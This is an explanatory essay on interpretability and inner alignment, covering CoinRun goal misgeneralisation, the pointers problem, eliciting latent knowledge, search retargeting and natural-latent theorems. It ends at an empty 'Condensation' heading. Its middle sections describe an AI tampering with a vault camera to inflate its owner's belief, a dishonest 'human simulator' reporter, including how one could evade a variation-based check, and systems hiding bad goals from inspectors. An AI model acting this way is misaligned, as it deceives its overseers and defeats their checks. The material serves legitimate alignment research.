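# Finding human-meaningful variables in neural networks, and what this has achieved for inner alignment

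## Latent variables, network internals and learned goals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, so we don't know beforehand which facts about an input the network keeps track of. The field of interpretability studies those steps, partly by searching for variables that a person would recognise, such as the state of a game board, a plan, or a belief that the current conversation is a test. Inner alignment is an AI safety problem that concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal that its training rewarded.

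Many researchers hope that finding human-meaningful variables in a neural network will help with inner alignment, because people could perhaps find the network's goal among them and check it. This hope is reasonable, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. A simple video game called CoinRun is enough to show how they differ, once a few terms are defined.

### Latent variables

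A latent variable is a quantity that a model of the world uses but that nobody observes directly. For example, if a coin that may be unfair lands heads 70 times in 100 flips, an observer sees the flips but has to infer the coin's bias, which is the probability *p* that it lands heads. If the observer initially treats every value of *p* as equally likely, they will put the chance of heads on the next flip at 71/102, or about 0.70.

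The bias is useful in the model because it summarises the information that flips carry about one another. Each flip gives a little information about all the others, but once *p* is known, the earlier flips don't help predict the next one. A patient's illness is related to their symptoms in much the same way. Much of what people care about is also latent, such as a friend's happiness. This gives rise to the pointers problem, the difficulty of saying what in the world such a variable refers to.

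A network that predicts coin flips well may compute something equivalent to *p* as an intermediate step. Finding out whether it does requires examining the network's internals.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, and passes it on. Each number is the output of one neuron, so a layer of 500 neurons turns every input into a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is defined by a fixed weight for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's output by its weight and adding the results measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Researchers call a neuron or direction a feature when they propose that it represents one concept.

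Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret as single variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

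When concepts overlap, they interfere, so a reading of one picks up traces of the others. Bereska and Gavves describe a small model that shows why overlap can still be worthwhile. It compresses a list of concept values **x** into a shorter list **h** = W**x**, then rebuilds the original as **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. This works best when concepts are sparse, meaning only a few are active at a time. If real networks represent concepts this way, researchers need to search for directions. Sparse autoencoders help with that search by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

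### Probing and steering

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. They record activations on many inputs for which they already know the variable's value, fit the probe to some of these, and test it on the rest. Raw accuracy can mislead when one value is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of agents whose task depends on a hidden state, therefore uses a measure called recovery, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. For example, a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of 0.75 if maj is 60%.

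Even perfect recovery shows only that the information is present. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so the variables they find may not cause anything downstream. To test for causation, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the activation while the network runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as the proposed meaning predicts. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each such edit with one of equal size in a random direction, because a large enough edit in any direction is likely to change behaviour. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), linear probes recovered the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from two networks that simulate the game (R² of 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The study still tested separately whether the networks used this information,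 by shifting activations along the probe's direction.

### Outer and inner alignment

The vocabulary for goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training selects a network by some criterion, such as reward in a game, which they call the base objective. The trained network's own objective is the learned objective, or in their term the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the base objective.

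Their example is a maze in which every door is red. An agent trained with rewards for reaching doors might learn to go to doors or to red things, and no one could tell which in that maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives would lead the agent to different places.

Hubinger and colleagues attribute a mesa-objective only to a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it has no mesa-objective. But every system, including a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from its behaviour. Much of the later work on learned goals drops the requirement of internal search, which is convenient but makes it easy to mistake a description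 of a network's behaviour for a claim about its internals. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative, and they had no example of a trained network that had gone wrong in this way.

### The moved coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of the behavioural side of the problem. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the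 coin to the end of the level.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case in which a system keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal that would also have done well in training. By contrast, an agent that falls into a pit fails because it lacks capability. The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so the reward was not at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes a badly chosen goal from a badly generalised one, and still uses the moved coin as its example of the latter.

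Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that cycles at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could easily come from better dodging, and Armstrong and colleagues also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner check in their own replication by making the coin invisible, using ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. The agent's reward was nearly identical, so it had collected coins only by bumping into them.

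Training on levels with the coin at the right could not determine which goal the agent learned, because the same policy is best for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end. A little variety in the coin's position during training is enough to distinguish the two goals. Koch and colleagues found that generalisation improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. Armstrong and colleagues used their proprietary algorithm to form two hypotheses about the reward from unlabelled test levels, then asked a person to pick one. With that single bit of information and further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent's success rate rose to 71.70%.

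The effect also appears in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in a language model's biased training questions is always A, and the model learns to pursue the answer's position. It is harder to predict which substitute goal a system will learn. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star, favouring colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that 108 maze agents trained on coloured shapes tended to favour shape over colour.

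Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to set the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young then model such preferences with a few latent variables that change during training. These variables are part of the researchers' model of the agent, inferred from its training history and choices rather than its activations. They are therefore good evidence about what the agents pursue, but no evidence about where in the network that pursuit comes from.

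### Four questions about a variable

Someone who reports finding "the coin" inside a network could be answering any of these questions:

1. Is the variable present in the activations?
2. Does the network use it?
3. Does a person judge it meaningful, and does it match the person's own concept?
4. Does it set what the system aims at?

There is evidence on all four for CoinRun. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the ordinary game, with the coin at the end, and extracted 16 directions from a middle layer. One direction, which they labelled "Coin", responded to coins, so the variable was present, at least in that layer of that agent.

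Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. Given the raw screen, this policy handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's second-to-last layer, it did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and seemed to be reacting to ledges. The test is indirect, since the second policy learned only what earned reward and may have ignored information that a probe would have found. The two results could both be right if the coin is detectable in the network's middle layers but no longer detectable by the time the network selects an action.

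Hilton and colleagues showed convincingly that the network uses its feature for buzzsaws, which are a hazard in the game. When they edited the weights to remove this feature, failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network had other ways of detecting them. The evidence on the coin is less clear, because the network has two outputs. One chooses the action. The other, the critic, estimates future reward, which helps in training but does not determine the agent's moves. Hilton and colleagues found that coins raised the critic's estimate. Koch and colleagues, in the 2022 version of their paper, found that the coin made no discernible difference to their own agent's critic (n = 950). The result with the invisible coin suggests that the choice of action hardly depended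 on the coin.

The label "Coin" was a human judgement and didn't fit perfectly. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once triggered the same response and raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. People also disagree about what counts as meaningful. Two of the researchers scored the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. For one agent trained on only 100 levels, one scorer found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25% and 70%.

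None of this determines what the agent aims at. When the researchers who had moved the coin ran Hilton's published network on their own test levels, it behaved like their agents and went on to the right-hand end unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. The network had a recognisable coin feature, which its critic used, but it did not go after coins. In training, a coin on the screen meant that reward was near, so detecting coins was useful for predicting reward whether or not the detector influenced where the agent went.

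The agent may not have had a destination. In the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it every time (n = 114). This behaviour fits "go right" better than "reach the end of the level", and going right while dodging obstacles may need no internal variable for a goal. Koch and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so a search of such a network for its learned objective, in the strict sense, might find nothing. Someone who found the coin feature and looked no further would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The researchers exposed the error by moving the coin, which they could do because they already suspected which two goals training had failed to separate.

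## Human values as functions of latent variables, and the link to inner alignment

The coin in CoinRun was easy to specify as a goal because it was visible on the screen. Most of what people would want from an AI system is latent, and so harder to specify. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that this makes it hard even to say what a system would be learning if it learned human values.

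### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) represents a person as an idealised agent. The agent's model of the world consists of variables X, connected by arrows that run from causes to effects. A utility function u gives each possible state of those variables a score. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(*a*)], which is the average score over the states that are possible under its model if it does *a*. Real people are much less tidy, but the difficulty arises even for this idealised agent.

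Most variables in such a model are latent, including ordinary things such as trees and cars. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Utility depends mostly on latent variables such as a friend's happiness, and the friend's smile matters only as evidence of that happiness.

People also care about the true state of such a variable, whatever they believe about it. Wentworth reached this view by thinking about a plaque on a spacecraft. Suppose a customer pays a company to etch their name on the plaque and send it out of the solar system. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, the customer will never find out, but they still didn't get what they wanted. The mathematics allows for this because an agent maximises *expected* utility when it doesn't know the actual utility, and the formula doesn't require it ever to find out.

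Some of the variables that people value never come to mind, because a complete model of the world can't fit inside a head that is itself part of the world. Programmers solve a similar problem with lazy evaluation, in which a program defines an infinite list by a rule and computes only the entries it needs. Wentworth thinks people model the world in much the same way and work out a variable only when a question depends on it. Decisions rarely require the other variables. If utility is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …, and a choice affects only X₃, the agent can compare f₃(X₃) across its options and ignore every other term. So a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. This also limits what an AI system could learn by watching people, because their choices don't show how much they value things that those choices don't affect.

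Finally, the things a person infers may not exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI system should do. Wentworth defines the pointers problem generally as determining which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI system that adopts the person's model will inherit its mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person's utility depends on may not be defined there.

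Many latent variables probably have a counterpart. Wentworth's example is the concept of a tree. Examining one tree reveals something about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. The theories of natural latents and condensation are attempts to support this hope with theorems.

One reader replied to Wentworth's ghost example that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so the person would go on protecting their family after learning that there are none. That seems right for the example as Wentworth gives it. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts supplied the name "pointers", proposed a harder version in a follow-up. In it, people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. An AI system might correctly predict how these people would change their minds on learning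 the truth, but they might not trust that change and might want help thinking it through.

Demski's more realistic example is depression. Many psychologists regard it as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying variable. An AI system could model every one of those links without having a variable for depression, and still have to work out what people want when they ask it to cure depression. Merely persuading patients that they are cured would be a failure. Demski doubts that a good translation between two models always exists. He suggests a different standard, that people should have reason to believe the system's estimates track what they care about. Patients already apply this standard when they trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of their depression over their own.

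Vanessa Kosoy, in a review below the post, considered the question important but not very new. It closely resembles de Blanc's "ontological crisis", in which a single agent replaces its model of the world and has to translate its goal into the new model. Her main criticism was that Wentworth leaves out learning. A person doesn't have one fixed model, so their utility function has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe.

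Kosoy sketches how that could work. The agent has a basic model with a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each of them. Every detailed hypothesis has its own set of states S and a map ι from S to S₀, and the reward for a detailed state *s* is r(ι(*s*)). For example, S₀ might distinguish only between "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is gone". One hypothesis could describe the vault as solid objects and another as atoms, each with its own rule for which of its states count as "in the vault". The agent can then switch between these hypotheses without changing its goal. Kosoy leaves the basic model incomplete, allowing a range of probabilities for what happens next, so that many worlds can fit it.

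This handles a change of physics well. But it leaves open what the agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations and differ about the thing it values, as they would for the missing plaque. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the open questions. It also isn't obvious how the AI system could do better than the person if it adopts their prior beliefs as well as their goals. Kosoy answers that the system has other ways to observe and act, which can include using a powerful computer.

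### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

The second step of Wentworth's argument, that people value the true state and not their estimate of it, has consequences that a small calculation can show. An owner keeps a diamond in a vault and checks on it through a camera. Before looking, she gives a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is there. The camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if it is there and 0.05 if it isn't. If she sees a diamond on the screen, Bayes' rule raises her belief to

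(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.891 / 0.896 ≈ 0.994.

If she sees an empty pedestal, her belief falls to 0.009 / 0.104, or about 0.087.

An AI system that runs the vault can guard the diamond, which gives a true chance of 0.95 that the diamond stays. It can instead tamper with the camera so that the screen always shows a diamond, but then the true chance is only 0.5. The owner doesn't know that tampering is possible.

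| Action | True chance that the diamond is there | Chance that the screen shows it | Owner's average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.95 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Tamper | 0.5 | 1 | 0.994 |

Under guarding, her average belief is 0.943 × 0.994 + 0.057 × 0.087, or about 0.943. (The chance that the screen shows a diamond is also about 0.943, but this is a coincidence.) A system that maximises her belief will therefore tamper, while one that maximises the chance that she still has a diamond will guard.

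The owner's arithmetic is correct, but her model has no variable for tampering. If she knew about it, she would learn nothing from the picture, her belief would be 0.5, and guarding would score higher. In general, if her model were accurate for every action, her average belief would equal the true chance, so maximising her belief would also maximise the true chance. It is therefore safe to optimise a person's estimate when the person already understands what the system is doing, but people want help from capable systems largely when they don't have that understanding.

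*The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example of the same error. An AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the news, and the system infers that they prefer killings to stay out of the news. Having people rank the system's actions instead would require them to predict what those actions will do, and their model of the world may not include such actions. A premodern thinker's model, for instance, would not have included genetic engineering.

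### Eliciting latent knowledge

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), but the numbers above do not. In the paper's version, a neural network called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video people like. Some of those actions will be too complicated for anyone to follow, and some may work by tampering with the camera. A network that accurately predicts the video from a tampered camera must in some form represent the tampering. The fact that the owner lacks is therefore somewhere in the network's latent variables, and the problem is to extract it. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is very close to the pointers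 problem.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the network, which they call the reporter. It uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases they understand well enough to label, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they don't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

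The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports the matching value. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and reports what a person would conclude from watching it. After tampering in the example above, the direct translator would answer 0.5, if the predictor's estimate is right, and the human simulator would answer 0.994.

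The two give the same answers on training cases that people have labelled correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour either. If people have mislabelled even a few cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. The same problem arose in CoinRun, but here it affects the tool meant to show people what a network has represented.

Since behaviour on the training cases can't separate the reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for another property that training could reward or penalise. One candidate is complexity, but penalising it favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, when the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor is. The translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts, and these grow longer as the predictor's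 model becomes larger and more foreign.

Penalizing computing time works somewhat better. A translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own. This advantage disappears if people need only easy inferences to answer the training questions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would preserve it.

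The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also include the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator uses only the video. A dishonest reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks a possible world that a person would consider consistent with the video and describes it. Its answers vary a great deal but carry no information about the diamond beyond what the video shows.

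Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that would keep working for systems far more capable than people. The counterexamples therefore show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but they are not evidence that an ordinary network, trained in the usual way, would learn the human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

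Christiano and colleagues also set aside most of the problem of ghosts by asking only questions that have a clear answer. One of their borderline cases involves a concept that is partly wrong. An AI system attributes flu to viruses, while its users attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party in the usual way, they would want the system to say that there was miasma, because something real underlies the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they would want it to say that there was none. They think that clear questions may be enough for safety, because a system that could reliably report whether people are safe and free to think would let people leave the harder questions about their values for later.

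### Whether inner alignment is a separate problem

In the comments on his post, Wentworth called inner alignment "orthogonal" to the pointers problem. He considered the pointers problem for values to be most of outer alignment. It is the problem of specifying what people want well enough that the specification could be used, assuming someone else can solve the separate problem of getting a system to follow it.

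He was replying to a commenter who divided the problem differently. The commenter argued that an advanced AI system would understand English, so people could find the matching variables in its model by describing what they mean. That would leave the "motivation problem" of making the system care about those variables. An alien might come to understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still not care about it at all.

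Wentworth's answer emphasized the word "find". Even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI's model, people have to know which ones they are, or have some other way to pick them out, before they can build a training signal or anything else on them. He gave the example of a system trained with rewards for getting a person to press a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what the person has in mind and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

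One participant separated two things that "understanding" a person's words might mean. A system could represent the same things in the world that the person's words refer to, or it could be very good at predicting how the person will react to words. These correspond closely to the direct translator and the human simulator. A later commenter thought that language models had more or less solved the problem, since people can ask for the butter and get the butter they meant. Current models do understand ordinary requests very well, but either kind of system could succeed at those requests.

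The commenter also pointed out that what counts as a sufficient pointer depends on the system. For an alien that obeys every command it understands, a precise sentence would be enough. For one that learns from rewards, people would need well-chosen examples. For one that could acquire human values only through neurosurgery, they would need to identify a particular cluster of neurons. Wentworth accepted these cases and argued that they all involve the same task of making sure the pointer picks out the intended thing and nothing else. Of the three, interpretability research resembles the surgical case.

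As definitions, then, the two problems are separate. CoinRun supports the separation, since the network with a recognisable coin feature still ran past coins.

The connection to inner alignment may nevertheless be closer. A network that runs the vault might have one variable that tracks the diamond and another that tracks the picture of the diamond. If training includes no tampering, the two nearly always agree, so the rewards don't determine which one the network's choices will depend on. Inner alignment then depends on which variable it is. To find out, a researcher must first be able to identify the variable that tracks the diamond, which is the pointers problem applied to the network's model. This argument is an inference from the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe reporters that answer questions, and don't frame the problem as one of which variable controls an agent.

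Whether the error is a failure of outer or inner alignment depends on how the system is rewarded. If the owner rewards the system whenever the screen shows a diamond, then the picture is the base objective. A network that pursues the picture is inner aligned, and the failure is one of outer alignment because the reward is wrong. If an inspector opens the vault each evening and rewards the system only when the diamond is really there, a network that pursues the picture is inner misaligned. A researcher could find the same variable controlling both networks, and would need to know how each was trained to tell which kind of failure it was.

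Demski came close to this view. In his follow-up he saw "a small element of inner alignment" in the problem of systems that seek reward itself. An agent with an accurate model of its training may conclude that reward comes from the reward mechanism. But the data also fit a model in which reward comes from achieving the task, and an agent that learned this second model would have adopted the intended values. Demski thought that feedback on *how* the system reasons might make it more likely to learn the second model. When a reader objected that many trained agents never come to care about reward, he replied more generally that feedback on outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model whatever produces the feedback.

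Christiano and colleagues go further than Demski. They divide their own problem into ontology identification (matching variables between two models) and learned optimisation, in which the network itself contains a process that searches or learns. They don't think the two can be separated precisely, and they are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other. They also expect that methods for eliciting latent knowledge would apply directly to a system that behaves well in training and plans to behave differently later, because in both cases training has to select an honest policy over a dishonest one with the same score. These methods don't yet exist, so this expectation carries less weight than the shared structure of the two problems.

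### Retargeting the search

Wentworth also makes the most explicit proposal for getting from internal variables to inner alignment. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that people with really good interpretability tools could set a system's goal directly. This assumes that the network has an internal concept for some suitable target, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals depending on its input. Such a process is a stronger form of the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require for a mesa-objective.

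Given both, researchers would identify the concept, identify the search process, and then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Wentworth says that this would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, since researchers could write in the right objective themselves instead of hoping that training produces it. In the vault example, they would find the variable for the diamond and connect it to the search in place of the variable for the picture.

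The proposal does not solve outer alignment, because someone still has to choose the target. Wentworth adds that the network may have no single concept matching the target, in which case researchers would have to compose it from concepts the network does have. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". He also thinks researchers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search could acquire a bad goal. He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

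The assumption about search has attracted the most criticism. Rohin Shah, the first author of the paper on goal misgeneralisation, thinks it will probably be false of the systems that matter. He argues that search relies on heuristics, shortcuts that make it fast enough to be useful. For example, A\*, a standard algorithm for finding paths, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. If a network's heuristics are specific to its old goal, its search will no longer work well when the goal is changed. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules for judging positions and tables of solved endgames are meant for winning games and would be of little use for keeping as many pawns as possible.

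Wentworth replied that a general search process can produce its own shortcuts by temporarily ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the same trick works for any two points in any maze. The shortcut depends on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. He also noted that people can take on a new job and work out how to do it. Shah then asked what one would retarget in a system that keeps generating new subgoals. Wentworth answered that one would retarget the outermost search, which could still call itself on smaller problems. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built like that and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

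The comparison with people can also count against the proposal. A critic of Wentworth's later work observed that a person can decide to spend ten minutes on a maths problem, so something in them can be retargeted for ten minutes. This doesn't mean their brain has a place where someone could write in a new purpose for the rest of their life. After the ten minutes, their habits, principles and attachments again guide what they do, and these are spread throughout the mind. If an AI system's values are spread out in the same way, there is no single input to rewire. The CoinRun agent may be a small example, since it may have no search process that anyone could redirect towards the coin.

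Another objection is that a system that already has bad goals might hide them from the people inspecting it, so the method has to work before such goals develop or be very hard to fool. Shah noted that other approaches can use weaker tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that its opponent's activations concern dangerous pathogens, which would help a human judge even if nobody understood the rest of the network. Such partial understanding does not help with retargeting. Critics also doubt that concepts such as love or humour will appear in a network whose architecture is unlike a brain's, even if concepts such as trees do.

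In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth's last step is still to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and retarget the search. He says it is much less settled how networks represent the structure of their environment than which structures the environment makes natural to represent. Researchers can test both of his assumptions because they are claims about trained networks, and some have already tried retargeting on a small network that solves mazes.

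## Theorems on when two minds share the same latent variables

Wentworth hopes that most of the latent variables people care about have counterparts in other minds. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this hope. It holds that the world favours certain high-level summaries, so very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites some everyday evidence for it. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out its possible meanings before hearing it. Trained networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

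The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Shared concepts therefore need an explanation, and several research groups have looked for theorems about when they must arise.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of two observable parts of the same environment, X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a latent variable Λᴬ to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, and Bob uses his own, Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask what conditions Λᴬ must satisfy for Alice to be sure that it is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses.

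Their answer rests on two conditions. One is mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

This means that for someone who knows Λ, one part carries no further information about the other. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

This means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is, at least approximately, a natural latent. It can be worked out from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

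The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ) for some function g, whatever Bob's latent is, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent mediates, which means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share passes through it. If Alice can work out her latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, her latent is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary, because the guarantee must hold for any mediating latent Bob chooses. He could use X₁ itself, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. X₁ alone must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too.

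If Alice is a person with a natural concept and Bob is an AI system, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's concept, but it may also contain much more. The two are guaranteed to determine each other only if both are natural.

Real variables rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Λ. They write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

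D(P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ])

The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), where H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε₁ and Alice's has redundancy error ε₂, then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation.

### A coin in two halves

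A coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and its flips are split into two halves. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the halves, however long they are, but redundancy is harder to satisfy.

Someone who sees only one half does best to guess 0.7 if it has more heads, guess 0.3 if it has more tails, and pick one of the two at random if there is a tie. Suppose the true bias is 0.7. Ten flips produce fewer than five heads with probability 0.047 and exactly five with probability 0.103, so the guess is wrong with probability 0.047 + 0.103/2, or about 0.099. With 100 flips, the guess is wrong with probability about 1 in 64,000.

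| Flips per half | Chance that one half gives the wrong bias | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Limit on translation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9% | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016% | 0 | 0.00006 bits | 0.00013 bits |

The bias has only one bit of uncertainty before any flips, so a limit of 0.64 bits is a weak guarantee. If Bob's latent is just a record of the first ten flips, reading Alice's variable from it will give the wrong answer about one time in ten. With 100 flips per half, the bias is a natural latent for practical purposes, because each half contains more evidence about the same coin. If every flip were a separate part, a guess from one part would be wrong 30% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large chunks.

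Their own example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The error is much larger than in the example with 100 flips, despite ten times as much data, because a latent variable is easiest to recover when its possible values are far apart, and here some of the possible coins are almost fair.

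### When the conditions fail

A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires some fact that can be determined with certainty from either part alone and that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Many related quantities have no such fact. For example, fathers' and sons' heights are correlated, but in the usual bell-curve model, knowing one height doesn't rule out any range of values for the other. In such cases, a useful approximate natural latent may not exist either.

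The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on predictions is also restrictive. They can disagree about the rest of the world, but they must agree about X₁ and X₂ and about how to divide the world into those parts. For example, the owner of the diamond in the vault had no variable for tampering. Let X₁ be the camera's picture and X₂ what an inspector would find on the pedestal. An AI system that is about to tamper with the camera expects these to differ, while the owner expects them to match. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this choice of X₁ and X₂, although it could still apply if they were two ordinary photographs of the diamond. This is a serious limitation because the pointers problem matters most when the AI system knows something that changes its predictions.

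### Condensation
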